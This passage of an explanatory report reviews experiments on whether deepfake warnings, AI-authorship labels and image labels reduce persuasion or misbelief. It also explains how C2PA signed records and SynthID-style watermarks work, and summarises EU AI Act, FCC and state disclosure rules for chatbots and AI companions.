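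## Do labels, warnings and watermarks undo these effects?

People can learn from a label that a video or picture is synthetic and still be influenced by it. Suppose an app labels a picture of a doctor handing over capsules as "AI-generated". A user may accept that the doctor doesn't exist but still come away thinking that antibiotics help against flu. To find out whether a warning works, researchers therefore need to ask whether people believed the warning, and also compare people who saw the content after a warning with people who never received the content's message.

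### A confession that viewers knew was fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, report three preregistered experiments with 673 people. Most earlier studies had used satirical deepfakes that participants might already have seen, so the researchers made their own videos. In the first two experiments, a fictional local official called John Carter admitted taking a bribe in a 60-second clip made to look like hidden-camera footage from a bar. The real version showed an actor, and the fake replaced his face with another man's. In a control version, slot machine noise covered the incriminating words. In the third experiment, a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessed to eating meat in a two-minute video. AI software made the fake version from only three minutes of film of the actor telling an unrelated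 story.

Before watching the video, some people read a specific warning that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". In the second experiment, others read a generic warning that deepfakes exist. Afterwards, everyone rated whether the person was guilty and whether the video was fake, on a scale from −3 to 3, and explained why. The midpoint was "impossible to say", the sensible answer for someone with no evidence. The table shows how many people judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

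| | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fake video | – | – | 53.3% |
| Experiment 2, fake video | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Experiment 2, real video | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Experiment 3, fake video | 87.5% | – | 56.0% |
| Experiment 3, real video | 83.3% | – | 78.9% |

The figure for the control version was 12.0% in the first experiment and 10.4% in the second. In the second experiment, the specific warning removed a little over 60% of the fake video's effect on guilt ratings, which averaged −0.29 for the control version, 2.14 for the fake without a warning and 0.62 for the fake with the specific warning.

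A fake video can still influence people who have been warned and think it is fake. Across the three experiments, 129 people saw a fake after a warning and said they thought it was fake. Of these, 64 still judged the person guilty because of the video (54%, 45% and 50% by experiment). When they explained how they knew it was fake, they mentioned visual flaws and other features of the video more often than the warning.

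The generic warning did not make people more likely to recognize the fake, but it lowered their guilt ratings about as much as the specific warning did. It also lowered guilt ratings for the real confession, from 2.18 to 1.49. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings because they may spread doubt about all videos. A specific warning on a real video can do similar damage. In the second experiment, it reduced the share of people who relied on the real confession from about 90% to 66%, an effect that would help a politician who wants to dismiss genuine footage.

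The main weakness of these experiments is that the fake video showed someone who did not exist. Participants might therefore have taken the question about guilt to mean "In this story, did he do it?" Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this in the written explanations but could not rule it out. The groups were also small, with 34 to 60 people each in the second and third experiments.

### Discrediting the witness as well

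Spearing and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, ran two much larger experiments, with 1,250 people in each. Both used the deepfake witness who accused a politician of a hit-and-run. The warning was also stronger. It described the content as "likely to be false" and stayed on the screen by itself for at least five seconds before the video began.

In the first experiment, which also compared accents, the warning lowered guilt ratings, but people who had read it still rated the politician guiltier than did people who had only read about the accident. In the second experiment, a narrator introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with old fraud convictions. The researchers expected the warning to work better when people had reason to distrust her.

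The warning worked less well when the witness was a convicted fraudster, accounting for only 1.0% of the variation in guilt ratings, compared with 6.4% when she was a doctor (partial eta squared of 0.010 and 0.064). The fraudster's bad reputation itself reduced guilt ratings, which probably left less for the warning to undo. Together, the warning and the bad reputation removed only about half of the effect that the video had when the witness was a doctor and there was no warning.

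Spearing and colleagues don't recommend this tactic outside the laboratory. When a deepfake shows a real person, attacking their character would punish them for words they never spoke. The warning worked best when the witness seemed credible, which offers some reassurance about fakes of trusted people, probably the most dangerous kind.

### Why the belief remains

Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Misinformation keeps shaping people's judgements even after they have received and accepted a clear correction. One explanation is that people build a mental model of an event, with a cause, a culprit and a result. Here, the deepfake supplies the driver. Once the warning discredits it, the model still has a crash and an injured woman, but no driver. People find such gaps uncomfortable and may keep using the only explanation they have.

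If this is right, naming another driver should work better than discrediting the video, but neither experiment tested this. The explanation fits the crash better than the bribe, because nothing about John Carter needed explaining until he appeared to confess. The bribe result may have a simpler explanation. Viewers learned from the warning that the video was fake, but not that Carter was innocent, and some may have suspected that a forger would choose a guilty man.

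Corrections that address the claim itself seem to work better. In Guo and colleagues' study, such corrections roughly halved belief in false headlines. Spearing and colleagues describe a study in which a warning that AI systems make mistakes did not, on its own, reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article, but a warning beforehand combined with a correction afterwards eliminated it.

### Labels on AI-written arguments

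An argument gives reasons that readers can assess for themselves, so a label about its author may matter less than a label on a video offered as evidence. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave people persuasive messages about public policies. Each message had a label naming AI as the author, a label naming a human, or no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it, the labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved, how accurate the messages seemed or whether people intended to share them.

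Other studies have found that labels reduce persuasion. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one, especially when the label described the human as an expert. This choice of comparison may partly explain why studies disagree. An expert's name can add authority that an unlabelled message lacks, so the gap doesn't show that the AI label reduced persuasion. For lawmakers, the relevant comparison is between an AI label and no label.

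A label that did reduce persuasion would also weaken true messages. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly made up for it. It also covers a study of 554 people in which talking to a language model reduced belief in Covid-19 conspiracy theories. The reduction was larger when people thought they were talking to a human, so disclosing that it was an AI would have made the conversation less effective.

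### Labels on pictures, and what happens to the other posts

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (*That's another doom I haven't thought about*, 2026) tested the effect of labels across a whole feed. They asked 1,354 people in the US and the EU to judge the claims in 24 social media posts. The posts combined true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made pictures in equal numbers. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture, and a third group saw labels that were wrong for one in three posts.

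The labels slightly improved people's ability to reject false claims with AI pictures, from 82.1% of these claims without a label to 84.9% with one. But they also made people less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures and more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures. The coefficients of the paper's statistical model imply changes of roughly 5 and 3 percentage points respectively, each at least as large as the benefit.

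Overall, people were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones when labels were present. Their sensitivity (d') was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, which only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). Their response bias did not change significantly, so the labels did not make people more sceptical in general. People seem to have treated "AI-generated" as a sign of falsehood and the absence of a label as a sign of truth. This habit would make an old photograph with a misleading caption more believable, because the photograph is real and gets no label.

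This may not happen everywhere. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that an earlier study of labels on written headlines found no such effect on unlabelled items. Labels on true news with AI pictures are also still unusual, and people may react differently once they have seen more of them. Still, about 76% of the people who saw the labels wanted them on real platforms, although 67% of those whose feed had perfect labelling thought they had spotted unlabelled AI pictures.

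### Spoken warnings, and warnings at the moment of decision

All of these experiments used written labels or warnings, so they don't show how well spoken ones work. A spoken warning at the start of a phone call is hard to miss, but the listener cannot go back to it later in the call. Gaiser and Utz's smart speaker experiments suggest that people can take in a spoken remark about where information comes from, at least when it names a disreputable source. That doesn't establish whether hearing "I'm an AI assistant" would make them check the next answer more carefully.

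Timing could matter too. The deepfake warnings came before the video, whereas the picture labels were visible while people made their judgements but still changed only a few in a hundred. Sending money is a different kind of decision from judging a headline. A bank could interrupt a large transfer with a message that warns that criminals clone relatives' voices and suggests calling the relative back. Unlike a label on a video, this would give a frightened customer something to do. An experiment on such messages would have to measure completed transfers, including the genuine ones that the message delays.

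### How watermarks and signed records work

Before a platform can label a picture, it has to know where the picture came from. Many platforms depend on users to declare their own AI content, which people who want to deceive others will not do. Two technical methods can help.

The first is a signed record, usually in a format called C2PA after the industry group that maintains it. When a generator makes a picture, it attaches data about the tool, the company and the editing history. It then computes a short digital fingerprint of the picture and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody changes the picture or the record, the fingerprint no longer matches and the check fails. Cameras can sign photographs too, and YouTube shows the note "Captured with a camera" when a valid record supports it. Such records could help counter politicians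 who call real footage fake.

A watermark, by contrast, is part of the picture or sound. A simple audio watermark might shift each of the 24,000 samples in a second of speech slightly up or down, following a secret pattern. The detector multiplies the recording by the same pattern and adds up the results, which mostly cancel out unless the speech is marked. If each shift is 1% of the typical strength of the sound and the samples vary independently, the watermark adds 0.01 × N to the total after N samples, against random variation of about √N. After one second that is 240 against 155, which is not enough to be sure the speech is marked. After a minute it is 14,400 against 1,200, and a total that large would almost never occur by chance. Commercial watermarks are more sophisticated, but they would still be hard to detect in a few seconds of sobbing on a bad line.

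OpenAI has attached C2PA records to generated images since 2024 and added Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark in May 2026. Its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains why the company uses both.

| | C2PA record | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Data attached to the file | The pixels or the sound |
| Information | Issuer, and often the model and time | Presence of the watermark, sometimes the model and time |
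| After a screenshot | Usually lost | May survive |
| OpenAI content it covers | Images | Images and audio |

On July 31, 2026, OpenAI extended the watermark to speech that GPT-Live produces in ChatGPT Voice and through the developer interface. Anyone can upload a recording to a public web page to check it for the watermark. According to OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the developer version of the check accepts up to 60 seconds of audio. Audio is checked only for the watermark, so the check cannot fall back on a signed record when compression or editing has damaged the watermark.

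A positive result from OpenAI's watermark check is good evidence that OpenAI's tools produced the sound. A negative result shows very little, because the watermark may have degraded, the recording may be older than the scheme, or another company's model may have made it. For example, the check would not recognise the ElevenLabs clones that fooled Lavan's listeners. It also needs a file, and Deborah Del Mastro had only a voice on the phone. Watermarks are therefore more useful to journalists, platforms and investigators, who have a recording and time to examine it, than to the person who answers a call.

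### What European law requires

Most of the duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, unless the use is purely personal and non-professional. Artistic and satirical works can use a lighter form of disclosure. A platform that only hosts a deepfake has no duty under this article. Companies that supply chatbots and voice assistants must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though small companies face lower limits.

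The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not legally binding, say that a voice system should begin with a statement such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". Neither a tone alone nor a sentence in the terms of use is enough. A company can skip the notice only if there is almost no doubt that the speaker is artificial, which will rarely be true of a natural-sounding system that the general public can call. The voluntary code of practice published in June 2026 adds rules for recordings. According to eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*, audio needs a spoken disclaimer, with reminders in longer pieces, and video needs labels at the start and at intervals.

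These rules should make people better informed, because most people believe labels. The experiments give less reason to expect that people will be harder to influence. A legal label has to state only that a video is artificial. Spearing's warning also stated that the video was probably false, and it appeared alone on the screen, but much of the video's effect remained. Repeated labels might work better, but none of these experiments tested them. Requiring chatbots to be identified also does not solve the problem of grounding, because a patient may know that an AI system is describing an X-ray without knowing that the upload failed.

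The AI Act also requires generators to mark their output in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market have until December 2, 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Because of this requirement, OpenAI began extending its provenance work to text in the EU in October. The marks will help platforms find AI content, but the study by Höltervennhoff's team suggests that wider labelling could make unlabelled falsehoods more believable.

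Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that on the same day in December, the EU banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover. A ban fits the evidence better than a label here, because such a picture can humiliate its victim even if everyone knows it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky likewise suggest that regulators consider removing or prohibiting harmful deepfakes instead of relying on warnings.

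### Robocalls and companions

American law treats cloned voices on the telephone mainly as a matter of consent. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers who use them generally need the recipient's permission in advance. The ruling came weeks after a robocall imitating President Joe Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. The consent rule doesn't depend on listeners recognising a fake or resisting its message, which is an advantage because they do both poorly. But it covers only outgoing calls, not an assistant that answers a restaurant's phone, and criminals who fake kidnappings are unlikely to comply with it.

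Rules on AI companions rely more on reminders. Since November 2025, New York has required companion services to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start and at least every three hours during continued use. A California law in force since January 2026 requires a notice whenever a reasonable person might mistake the AI for a human and, for users the company knows are minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed reminding users to pause after two hours of continuous use. The EU guidelines describe periodic reminders as probably necessary where users may become attached, but set no interval.

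In the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, the heaviest user averaged about 28 minutes a day. A three-hour reminder would hardly ever have reached any of the participants, including those whose heavier use was associated with worse outcomes. It would reach the few people who talk for whole evenings, and they may need it most. But they already know they are talking to a machine, so a suggestion to stop for the night may help them more than being told that again. Companies could test this by randomly varying the reminders' wording and timing and following users for several months.
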